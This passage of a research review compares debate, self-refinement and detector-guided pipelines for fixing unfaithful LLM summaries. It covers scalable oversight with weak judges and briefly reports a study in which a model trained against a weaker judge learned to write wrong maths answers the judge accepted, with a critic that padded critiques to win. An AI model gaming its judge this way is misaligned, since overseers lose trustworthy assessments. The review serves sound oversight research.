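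Irving and colleagues also considered answers too long for a judge to read, such as a 100-page summary. The agents would reveal small parts of the question or answer to the judge. This works only if they can't fake what they reveal, so later experiments often use a program that checks each quotation against the source.

In the bus-lane case, an agent attacking the summary could quote the line about the postponed vote, and a judge who had never seen the document could reject "approved" on that basis. Added information is harder to refute, because no single quotation can prove that the document doesn't mention something. If a summary says that the mayor praised the plan, the agent defending the summary would have to quote the praise, and the judge would have to reject the statement if the agent couldn't.

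### When the judge can read the source

Most of the evidence on judged debate comes from reading comprehension, maths and code, so it applies to summaries only indirectly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters had the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, while the judge saw only their arguments and verified quotations. Debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and human judges' from 60% to 88%, but a model judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5%.

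Earlier experiments gave judges a short time to read the story, and one or two turns of debate didn't significantly help them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a benefit after hiding the story completely and letting judges ask questions and decide when to stop. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists these changes as likely reasons for the different result.

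*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks. On the three where the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On text tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone, and it made a judge of equal strength less accurate. A judge checking a summary can usually read the source document too, so debate has to help it notice something in a text it already has.

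A critic can sometimes help a judge recognize wrong answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* with programming tasks and logic puzzles, letting judges see the whole problem and a proposed answer. In three of five model pairings, judges were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a debate than after hearing only from the model that wrote the answer. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the same is true of summaries, one good critique may be more useful than a long debate.

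Weak judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they argue against each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared adversarial debate with a format in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

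Newer AI judges don't always benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% and GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

Judged debate can also serve as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. This problem is similar to the inflated scores that result when one detector both guides and grades a correction. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two points higher and held up as training continued. The researchers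 had to limit the critic's length because it otherwise wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time. They suggest applying the method to summaries of long documents in future work.

### Design choices

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 papers on debate and found that most use much the same design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote settles the result. They argue that researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. They also exclude one-way feedback from their definition of debate, so a system in which GPT-4 critiques Llama's summary and Llama rewrites it wouldn't count.

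Mixing models is the most obvious way to get different opinions, but giving copies of one model different roles can also help. When Du and colleagues told their agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on exam questions rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. The two debaters in Kim and colleagues' system also differ only in their instructions.

Du and colleagues found that adding agents improved performance on arithmetic. On the TofuEval summaries, Wan and colleagues added Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o and Claude at every step, and the MiniCheck score rose from 83.5 to 84.2, a gain small enough to be noise. A third agent is still useful for breaking ties when two agents disagree.

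Adding agents also gives each one more text to read. To reduce this load, Du and colleagues summarised the other agents' answers before each round, which improved their results. This is riskier when the task is correcting a summary, because the shortened answers could misstate what an agent wrote. It therefore seems sensible to give every agent the source document again in each round.

The remaining choice is how many rounds to run. Du and colleagues saw no further gain on arithmetic after four rounds, and ReConcile's accuracy on StrategyQA levelled off after two. On summaries, debate may be over even sooner. In Wan and colleagues' study, two agents eventually agreed on the labels of 813 sentences, 751 of them before reading each other's answers. The agents agreed on another 50 after one round, but the balanced accuracy of those labels was only 52.7%, little better than chance, so longer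 debates mostly brought agreement on sentences that neither agent could judge.

Stopping at the first agreement saves money, but it also leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. On the 751 sentences where the agents agreed from the start, balanced accuracy was 76.2%, so many of those labels were wrong. Two agents that are both wrong about a yes-or-no label always agree, so this rule ends the debate before either has read the other's reasons.

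## Can a model find the errors in its own summary?

Neither self-refinement nor debate can correct an error that goes unnoticed, and models are better at fixing errors than at finding them. How well either method works therefore depends mostly on how many errors a model catches and how many accurate sentences it flags by mistake.

### The case against unaided self-correction

Early results were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people given model-written critiques found more flaws in model-written summaries than people without them, in about the same time. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. But the largest increase was in minor flaws, and the critiques helped more with missing content than with inaccuracies. People also decided which critiques to accept, a safeguard that self-refinement doesn't have.

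Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models without the outside help in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The models answered a question, then reviewed their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With correct answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
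| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the last column, a program stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right, so the model could never change a correct answer but got another try after a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, these extra tries would raise the score even if the model were guessing. Earlier studies had reported such gains as self-correction.

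When GPT-3.5 wasn't given the correct answers, it was more likely to change a correct maths answer to a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. The common-sense questions had plausible wrong options, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to review its answer pushed it to pick a different option.

They also found that refinement can look effective because the first prompt was poor. On one writing task from *Self-Refine*, clearer initial instructions alone raised the score from 53.0 to 81.8, and refinement then lowered it to 75.1. A first prompt that requires faithfulness might likewise provide some of the gain from refining summaries.

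Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five tasks, including sorting words and doing arithmetic. They asked five models to identify the first wrong step in each solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct, although people without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its answers improved on all five tasks.

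The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no successful self-correction on general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted model. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable external feedback, when it had large-scale training in self-correction, or when the task suited the method.

### Does the argument hold for summaries?

The models in those reasoning tests are out of date. Checking a summary should also be easier than checking a calculation, because the model has the source document in its prompt and only needs to compare the two texts.

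A maths experiment suggests that giving a model the correct answer may not be enough for it to find an error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a student's wrong solution and a correct one, and asked where the student first went wrong. The models still struggled. A step in the student's solution could differ from the correct one without being wrong, much as a faithful summary can differ in wording from its source.

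Results on summaries are also poor, at least for models from 2024. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, asked Llama 3 70B whether each of 266 interview summaries from TofuEval was faithful. It approved almost all the faithful summaries, but also 86% of the unfaithful ones. Llama hadn't written these summaries, so a preference for its own text can't explain the result. Koupaee and colleagues attribute the missed errors to fluency, since a well-written sentence is easy to accept.

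They also noticed that models could often correctly explain why a summary was unfaithful once the prompt told them that it was. Similarly, Wadhwa and colleagues found that their small critic models could explain errors in sentences a detector had flagged but almost never found the errors unaided. The models seem able to recognize errors but need to be told that there are some.

### Bias towards one's own text

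A model may have extra difficulty checking its own summary because it can repeat the misreading that caused the error and tends to rate its own text too highly. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this kind of failure a "self-correction blind spot".

These effects are hard to tell apart from general weakness at checking. PaLM 2 wrote all the solutions that Tyen and colleagues used, and it located at most 25% of the mistakes, less than half of GPT-4's score. But GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, which hadn't written any of the solutions, scored below 17%, so GPT-4 may have outscored PaLM 2 because it was a better checker, not because PaLM 2 had a blind spot for its own mistakes.

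For someone correcting summaries, whether an outside signal helps matters more than the cause. The best direct evidence is the clinical study by Seethakantha and colleagues, which compared self-refinement with and without a detector on the same task.

### A detector in the clinical loop

Llama 3.1 8B wrote discharge instructions from accounts of hospital stays and then revised them. In the unaided version, the prompt told the model that its draft contained "potential issues" but not where they were. In the guided versions, a detector marked suspect phrases, and the model had to correct each one, remove it, or keep it if it was accurate.

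The study used two detectors. MedCAT is a program that links medical terms in the source and the summary to standard vocabularies, then flags terms in the summary that the source doesn't support. The other, which the researchers call MedAlign, is a language model prompted with a list of types of clinical error.

The researchers also used the guided revisions as training data. They paired each first draft with its revised version and trained the model to prefer the revision, a method called direct preference optimisation. The trained model writes its summary in one pass, without a detector.

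The table splits the two blinded clinicians' agreed counts into statements with no support in the source and statements that contradict it.

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Unaided self-refinement | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Refinement with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Refinement with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training, MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |
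| Training on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |

Unaided refinement removed most of the contradictions but added more unsupported statements than it removed, and unsupported medications rose from one to six. One likely reason is that the model was also instructed to add important information missing from the draft, and each addition could introduce an error. The guided prompts included the same instruction, and refinement with MedCAT also ended with more unsupported statements than it started with.

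Preference training, by contrast, cut unsupported statements by two thirds but left as many contradictions as before. The total of 15 doesn't show this weakness, which matters to patients because a summary that contradicts the record may, for example, give the wrong dose.

Training on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled the total number of errors. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) give a plausible explanation in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. Doctors often include things they know about a patient that aren't in the source text, so a model trained on their summaries learns to add unsupported details. When the researchers removed these details from 100 training examples, hallucinations by Llama 2 70B fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary.

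Seethakantha and colleagues report reductions of 24% and 48%, from 29 hallucinations in the unrefined summaries to 22 and 15. They also report reductions of 29% with MedAlign and 19% with MedCAT, but these are relative to the 31 hallucinations left by unaided refinement.

All of these counts are small. The paper doesn't give the number of summaries, but its benchmark comes from Hegselmann and colleagues, who used 20 source texts, so each method probably produced about 20 summaries. The clinicians' average quality ratings fit this estimate, since they all match multiples of 1/40 after rounding, as they would with 20 summaries and two raters. If there were 20, unaided refinement left about 1.6 hallucinations per summary and MedAlign about 1.1.

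The gap between 31 and 22 hallucinations is weak evidence that the methods differ. By a rough estimate, if each of those 53 hallucinations were equally likely to occur under either method, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. The gap between 29 and 15 is more convincing, since a split that uneven would happen about one time in 20. But errors tend to cluster in a few summaries, which makes large gaps more likely by chance than these estimates suggest. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, summaries averaged 2.60 hallucinations with a standard deviation of 2.39, whereas independent errors would give about 1.6. The totals of 22 and 15 are also the best results among the variants tried, so they probably overstate the improvement.

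Results from two smaller models give some support to preference training. Hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B, and a single clinician counted them. The evidence is reasonably clear that unaided refinement failed to help Llama 3.1 8B, but the size of the detectors' benefit remains uncertain.

### When does a second reader help?

Adding a detector or another agent helps only if it catches errors that the first model misses, and even then the gain can be surprisingly small.

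Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flag 20% of supported ones. Each has a balanced accuracy of (70% + 80%) / 2 = 75%. Now suppose the system flags a sentence if either detector does.

If the two detectors make independent mistakes, both miss the same unsupported sentence 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. A supported sentence has to pass both, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Balanced accuracy is (91% + 64%) / 2 = 77.5%.

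Real detectors tend to find the same sentences difficult. If each is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes have a correlation of r, then the chance that both are wrong about a sentence is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With r = 0.8, both miss an unsupported sentence 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 25.8% of the time, so together they catch 74.2%. Both pass a supported sentence 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 76.8% of the time, using the same formula with the pass rate, 0.8, in place of p. Balanced accuracy is now (74.2% + 76.8%) / 2 = 75.5%, half a percentage point better than one detector alone.

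The last two columns show what this means for 100 sentences, 10 of them unsupported.

| Detectors | Errors caught | Good sentences passed | Balanced accuracy | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 80% | 75% | 7 | 18 |
| Two, independent mistakes | 91% | 64% | 77.5% | 9 | 32 |
| Two, correlation 0.8 | 74.2% | 76.8% | 75.5% | 7 | 21 |

Even if the detectors make independent mistakes, the extra one catches about two more errors but raises 14 more false alarms. Adding a detector can also lower balanced accuracy. If each detector missed 20% of errors and wrongly flagged 30% of good sentences, two independent detectors would together catch 96% of errors but pass only 49% of good sentences, and balanced accuracy would fall from 75% to 72.5%.

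Tyen and colleagues saw the same trade-off in practice. The more calls they used to check each solution, the worse the models did on solutions without mistakes, probably because each call was another chance to flag a mistake that wasn't there.

If a sentence is flagged only when both detectors agree, they would catch only 49% of errors but pass 96% of good sentences, assuming the original error rates and independent mistakes. This rule might suit a system where unnecessary rewrites are a serious problem.

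Debate could improve on both rules, since an agent can correct a miss or withdraw a false alarm after reading its peer's reasons. But the agents have to disagree at the start, which is unlikely if both are copies of a model that approves nearly everything. Assigning them opposite positions is one way to make them disagree.

### Agents told to disagree

Koupaee and colleagues assigned positions. They used four copies of Llama 3 70B and told two of them that they had judged the summary faithful and two that they had judged it unfaithful, whatever the truth. The debate then ran as follows:

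1. Each agent reads the source document, the summary, 13 rules for judging faithfulness and the assigned opening positions. It then gives a label and an explanation, and is free to change its position.
2. If all four agents agree, the debate ends.
3. Otherwise they read each other's arguments and try again, for up to three rounds.
4. If they still disagree, several further copies of the model read the final arguments in different orders and vote on the label.

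An agent that is free to choose its verdict might approve the half-corrected summary, "On 3 May the council discussed the bus-lane plan, which will cut delays by a tenth." An agent that starts from the verdict "unfaithful" has to look for a reason, and the only good one is that the summary changes the source's "might" to "will."

The researchers tested this on 266 summaries of council meetings and 266 of interviews, all from TofuEval, and on two sets of 558 news summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for whole summaries.

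| Method | Meetings | Interviews | CNN news | XSum news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 68.2 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| One model, majority of several answers | 69.1 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Debate without assigned positions | 69.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 70.2 |
| Debate with opposite positions | 75.1 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 |
| Three such debates, all agents vote | 78.1 | 69.3 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
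| MiniCheck | 68.1 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 74.3 |

Debate without assigned positions was barely better than a majority vote over one model's answers, and on CNN news it was worse. Assigning opposite positions added between 3.5 and 6.6 points. Extra sampling alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because in a separate test with GPT-4o mini, one debate with opposite positions beat a majority vote over 40 separate answers on three of the four datasets.

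MiniCheck, a far smaller program that is cheaper to run, did about as well as the three debates on every set except the meetings. But debate also produces reasons, which a critic or refiner could use.

Assigning positions also produced more false alarms. The interview set contained about 116 unfaithful summaries and 150 faithful ones. A single answer from Llama caught about 16 of the unfaithful summaries, with two false alarms. Debate without assigned positions caught 32, also with two false alarms, and debate with opposite positions caught 57, with 24 false alarms. In a correction system, those 24 faithful summaries might be changed unnecessarily, and about half the unfaithful ones would still be missed.

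The balance of starting positions strongly affected the error rates. With three simultaneous debates on the interview summaries, starting two agents at "faithful" and three at "unfaithful" gave a miss rate of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. Reversing the split gave 72% and 4%. The assigned positions contained no information about the summary, so a swing this large suggests that the agents often conformed to the majority and that the method works partly by making a lenient model stricter.

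### When there is no right answer

Some disagreements between agents come from an ambiguous sentence rather than an agent's mistake. For example, the source supports "On 3 May the council delayed the bus-lane plan" if it means that the council put off its vote, but not if it means that the bus lane will open later than planned.

Koupaee and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading and the readings lead to different verdicts. Professional linguists checked 770 sentences from the council-meeting summaries, and two experts reviewed their labels. They found 131 ambiguous sentences, or 17%. Some relied on an unstated inference, and others used vague words or took a remark out of context. Before the experts' review, the linguists' agreement on which sentences were ambiguous was only about 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

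The arguments from a debate helped a model identify ambiguous sentences. A model that read the arguments along with a list of ambiguity types reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 59.3% when it had only the list. Asking one model for a verdict 41 times and treating a close split as a sign of ambiguity gave 52.0%, hardly better than chance. Evidently, a model can repeatedly give the same verdict on a sentence that has two readings.

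Every detection method agreed better with the human labels after the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences. Some of the detectors' apparent errors are therefore disputes about meaning. It is probably sensible to reword an ambiguous sentence so that only the supported reading remains, even if the agents never agree on a label.

### Checking against outside evidence

Making a model look up each fact is another way to help it find errors. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) tested two systems that do this, CoVe and RARR, on 819 news summaries from SummEdits, the collection with planted errors. In both systems, GPT-4o mini writes questions about the summary, answers them from a source of evidence and then rewrites the summary to fit the answers.

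The researchers varied whether the model used its own knowledge, excerpts from search results or the original article as evidence. The table shows a factuality grade, assigned by a language model, and a contradiction score, where lower is better. Both are out of 100 and compare the corrected text with a correct reference summary.

| Evidence | RARR: factuality | RARR: contradiction | CoVe: factuality | CoVe: contradiction |
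|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 62 | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| Google excerpts | 56 | 32 | 50 | 34 |
| Bing excerpts | 60 | 35 | 46 | 35 |
| DuckDuckGo excerpts | 49 | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Original article | 67 | 19 | 63 | 18 |

The original article was the best evidence, roughly halving the contradiction score compared with the model's own knowledge. Vladika and colleagues conclude that web search is needed. It reduced contradictions in most cases, but none of the search engines raised RARR's factuality grade. Passages from the full web pages got grades of 50 or 51, worse than short excerpts, because they often included irrelevant material.

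These systems correct text to match facts about the world, so they can add facts that the source document doesn't contain. One summary with a planted error said that "biologists" had studied a telescope image of a galaxy cluster. CoVe detected the mistake but replaced the summary with a general account of what the telescope is for. RARR made smaller changes, probably because its prompt included six worked examples. On a sample of 10 summaries, 25 human raters preferred RARR's results. The scoring penalised all additions, even true ones, which may partly explain CoVe's low scores.

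A system that corrects summaries for faithfulness already has the best evidence in this experiment, the source document, but the model still has to consult it properly. The questions are a weak point because an error stays in the summary if no question covers it.

### Keeping the checker away from the summary

A checker that reads the summary and the source together may look for ways to make them agree. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, call this confirmation bias and try to prevent it by hiding the summary from the checker. MARCH is a training method in which one model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays three roles:

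1. The writer reads the documents and writes a text.
2. The questioner turns statements in the text into questions and answers.
3. The checker answers the same questions from the documents, without seeing the text or the questioner's answers.
4. A program compares the two sets of answers. If any pair differs, the model receives a penalty.

The checker answers several times and uses the majority answer, which reduces random mistakes. Training needs no human labels. As in *LongSumEval*, a mismatch between the answers points to an error.

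MARCH as tested would still miss the word "approved" in the bus-lane summary, because its questions cover only numbers. One question could be "By what fraction will the plan cut delays?", and both answers would be a tenth. The change from "might" to "will" would also go undetected because the question repeats it, so hiding the summary doesn't fully hide its errors.

Even so, the training seems to have improved summaries. On RAGTruth, a test that includes summaries, the share of outputs that a large language model judged consistent with the source rose from 71.3% to 86.7% or 92.7%, depending on the training data. On the difficult cases in FaithBench, it rose from 37.5% to 56.9% or 52.8%. The researchers chose which saved version of the model to report by its average score on the test sets themselves, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

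The results also don't show that hiding the summary caused the gains, because Li and colleagues didn't train a comparable model whose checker could see it. The gains could come from checking individual facts or from the strict penalty. A version that trained only the writer scored 88.7% on the RAGTruth summaries when any mistake drew the full penalty, but 80.0% when the penalty depended on the share of wrong answers.

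The strict penalty also favors texts with fewer numbers, because they give the checker fewer chances to find a mismatch. The number of questions fell during training, and the researchers largely stopped the decline by telling the questioner to ask at least three questions about each text.

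## Which does better on the same summaries?

Most studies of self-refinement and debate use different summaries, models and scores, so their results are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They corrected the same summaries using one or two agents, and one or two models, at each step of the detect, critique and refine method.

They used the versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet available on 12 October 2024. Both are now two years old, though faithfulness may have improved less since then than other abilities. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) tested 28 models and found no meaningful gain in faithfulness from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

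To test each step separately, Wan and colleagues took 300 summaries from TofuEval, 150 of MediaSum interviews and 150 of MeetingBank council meetings. In each set, they tuned their methods on 30 summaries and tested them on the other 120.

### Detecting errors

The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, on 324 sentences from interview summaries and 328 from meeting summaries.

| Detector | Interviews | Meetings |
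|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.8 | 69.8 |
| AlignScore | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude alone | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Two copies of Claude | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 74.3 | 80.2 |

Same-model debate gained 0.4 points in one case and lost 0.2 to 1.6 in the other three. This fits the results of Koupaee and colleagues, in which copies of Llama barely beat a majority vote until they received opposite starting positions. Mixed-model debate beat Claude, the better single model, by 1.6 points on interviews and 2.5 on meetings, probably because the two models make different mistakes.

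These gains could come from very few sentences. For example, if 50 of the 324 interview sentences were unsupported, catching one more of them would raise balanced accuracy by one percentage point.

It is also unclear how much the discussion itself contributed. The labels that agents settled in their first exchange were barely more accurate than chance. Yet Wan and colleagues also found that the first exchange usually improved the overall score more than any later one.

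Both results are possible if the agents tended to settle on "unsupported". Unsupported sentences are rare, so each one counts for more in balanced accuracy than a supported sentence. A debate that leans towards flagging sentences can therefore raise the score even if it is often wrong about the disputed ones. Separate figures for misses and false alarms would show whether this happened, but Wan and colleagues report only the combined score.

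### Writing critiques

To evaluate the critique step, Wan and colleagues measured how often a critique identified the same error as the human annotator. Given human labels of which sentences were unfaithful, GPT-4o alone found the right error 95.1% of the time and Claude alone 98.5%, which left little room for improvement. Selection by two copies of Claude reached 99.2%.

A more realistic test used the labels from the mixed-model debate. The table shows the percentage of critiques that identified the right error.

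| Critic | One agent | Two agents, selection | Two agents, free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 69.5 | 62.1 |
| Claude | 68.3 | 68.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | – | 68.9 | 66.1 |

The detectors missed about 29% of the errors, so even perfect critics could score only about 71%. Selection by two copies of GPT-4o came within about a point of that limit, so better detection would help far more than better critiques.

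Free rewriting did worse than selection for every pair, and the critiques got worse as the debate went on. With two copies of GPT-4o, the critiques reported no error for 35.0% of the real errors, up from 29.9% with one copy. The debate seems to have led the agents to drop some correct objections.

Having a separate critique step mattered more than the number of critics. The reasons detectors give for their labels identified the right error at most 57.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the best separate critiques.

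GPT-4o judged whether the critiques matched the human explanations. On a sample of 50, its agreement with two of the researchers averaged 0.61, where 1 is perfect, while the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.80. Differences of a point or two between critics are therefore not very informative.

### Rewriting and choosing

In the rewriting test, the models revised the summaries using the critiques that two copies of Claude selected. The original summaries had an average MiniCheck score of 78.3 across interviews and meetings. The table shows the average after rewriting.

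| Rewriter | One agent | Two agents, selection | Two agents, free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Claude | 82.8 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | – | 83.4 | 81.4 |

One copy of GPT-4o raised the score by 6.3 points, and selection with a second copy added only 0.3. Wan and colleagues suggest that a strong model with a good critique can do this step alone. They also noticed that copies of the same model write very similar texts, so there is little difference between the options.

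Free rewriting again hurt the results. A single copy of Claude gained 4.5 points over the original summaries, but two copies that kept revising after reading each other's texts gained only 0.8. With critiques from GPT-4o instead, the two copies of Claude scored 78.5, almost the same as the original summaries. Two copies of GPT-4o scored slightly higher with free rewriting than with selection, but the difference was not statistically significant, and selection scored higher with the other set of critiques.

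In a separate test, agents had to pick the only faithful summary from a set. With the smallest sets of interview summaries, Claude chose correctly 84.6% of the time, while two copies of Claude and the mixed pair both reached 92.3%. On meetings, the mixed pair scored 81.3% and Claude 78.1%. The single-model percentages all match fractions of 26 for interviews and 32 for meetings, so the gains probably amount to two more correct choices on interviews and one more on meetings.

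With the largest sets of candidate summaries, the mixed pair chose correctly 45.5% of the time on interviews and 62.5% on meetings. MiniCheck, which picks the summary with the highest score, chose correctly 53.3% and 76.7% of the time. Debate is therefore better suited to small sets of candidates.

### A third agent and a weak partner

Adding Gemini 1.5 Flash as a third agent didn't improve on the best arrangement of two models. Wan and colleagues reached an average MiniCheck score of 84.9 with only GPT-4o and Claude, by choosing the best arrangement for each step. The score was 84.7 when they added Gemini to the detection step of that arrangement, and 84.2 when they used it at every step. A third model may still save some of the work of finding the best arrangement.

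Debating with a weaker model made GPT-4o slightly less accurate. On interviews, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 72.1% alone and 71.1% when it debated with Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 62.2% alone. In the critique test with human labels, GPT-4o's score fell from 95.1% to 93.8%. When the two models disagreed, Llama adopted GPT-4o's answer about 82% of the time. In the other 18%, GPT-4o switched to Llama's wrong answer.

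### The complete pipelines

The final recipe, called MAMM-Refine, uses a different arrangement for each step:

1. GPT-4o and Claude debate whether each sentence is faithful.
2. Two copies of Claude each write a critique of every flagged sentence and select the better one.
3. Two copies of GPT-4o each rewrite the summary and select the better version.

Wan and colleagues compared the full recipe with simpler pipelines on the MediaSum interviews, the MeetingBank meetings and the longer UltraChat summaries. The table gives the MiniCheck score, followed by GPT-4's faithfulness grade out of 5 in brackets. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significantly worse than the full recipe's.

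| Pipeline | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 74.4* (4.1*) | 82.1* (3.6*) | 77.6 (3.8*) |
| Rewrite: GPT-4o | 77.6 (4.3) | 76.9* (3.6*) | 75.8 (4.0*) |
| Rewrite: two GPT-4o | 78.3 (4.3) | 77.9* (3.7*) | 76.7 (4.1*) |
| Detect: Claude; rewrite: GPT-4o | 77.4 (4.3) | 81.9* (3.7*) | 78.3 (4.0*) |
| Detect: GPT-4o and Claude; rewrite: GPT-4o | 77.8 (4.3) | 81.1* (3.7*) | 78.3 (4.0*) |
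| Critique and rewrite: GPT-4o | 78.9 (4.5) | 85.1 (3.9) | 80.0 (4.3) |
| Critique: GPT-4o; rewrite: two GPT-4o | 78.9 (4.5) | 85.2 (4.0) | 80.6 (4.3) |
| Critique: two Claude; rewrite: two GPT-4o | 81.7 (4.5) | 86.7 (4.0) | 80.8 (4.3) |
| Three steps: GPT-4o | 79.2 (4.4) | 86.6 (4.0) | 80.5 (4.1*) |
| Three steps: Claude detects and critiques, GPT-4o rewrites | 78.7 (4.4) | 86.1 (4.0) | 81.3 (4.2) |
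| Three steps: two GPT-4o throughout | 79.9 (4.4) | 87.0 (4.0) | 79.9 (4.2) |
| Full recipe | 82.4 (4.4) | 87.4 (3.9) | 81.5 (4.3) |

The three-step pipeline with one copy of GPT-4o is the closest thing here to self-refinement, although it revised summaries written by other models. It achieved most of the full recipe's improvement, raising the MiniCheck score by 4.8 points on MediaSum, 4.5 on MeetingBank and 2.9 on UltraChat, compared with 8.0, 5.3 and 3.9 for the full recipe.

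Debate between copies of the same model made little difference. Two copies of GPT-4o at every step scored 0.7 points higher than one copy on MediaSum and 0.4 higher on MeetingBank, but 0.6 lower on UltraChat.

### What the significance marks cover

The paper's abstract says that using several agents and several models "significantly boosts performance". The tests of statistical significance mostly support a narrower claim, that the full recipe improves on the original summaries and on pipelines without a critique step. Even then, its MiniCheck gain over the original UltraChat summaries is not significant. The recipe's only significant lead over another three-step pipeline is over GPT-4o's, in the grades for UltraChat summaries. Its 3.2-point lead over GPT-4o on MediaSum, the most impressive result for debate, is not significant. The recipe also has no significant lead over the pipelines that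 only critique and rewrite.

Wan and colleagues point out that the full recipe is the only three-step pipeline to improve significantly on the original summaries by both measures on both MediaSum and MeetingBank. That doesn't mean it is significantly better than the other pipelines, because two methods with nearly equal scores can fall on either side of the significance threshold. On MeetingBank, for example, the recipe scores 87.4 on MiniCheck and two copies of GPT-4o score 87.0.

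The recipe's scores on MediaSum and MeetingBank may also be slightly too high. The earlier comparison of rewriting methods used the same test summaries as the final evaluation, and the chosen method's scores, 82.4 and 87.4, are also the recipe's final results. Choosing a method partly for its scores on a test tends to inflate those scores. UltraChat was not used to choose the method, and there the recipe beat GPT-4o alone by 1.0 point and the pipeline with one copy of each model by 0.2.

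### Where the gain comes from

The critique step made the biggest difference. The original MeetingBank summaries had a MiniCheck score of 82.1, which fell to 76.9 when GPT-4o rewrote them without a critique and rose to 85.1 when it wrote a critique first. Rewriting with a critique therefore scored 8.2 points higher than rewriting without one on MeetingBank, 4.2 higher on UltraChat and 1.3 higher on MediaSum.

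Debate about the labels added much less. The full recipe adds detection by GPT-4o and Claude to the pipeline in which two copies of Claude write the critiques and two copies of GPT-4o rewrite. This raised the pipeline's score by 0.7 points on each of the three sets. So detection, the step where mixed-model debate helped most clearly on its own, had only a small effect on the finished summaries.

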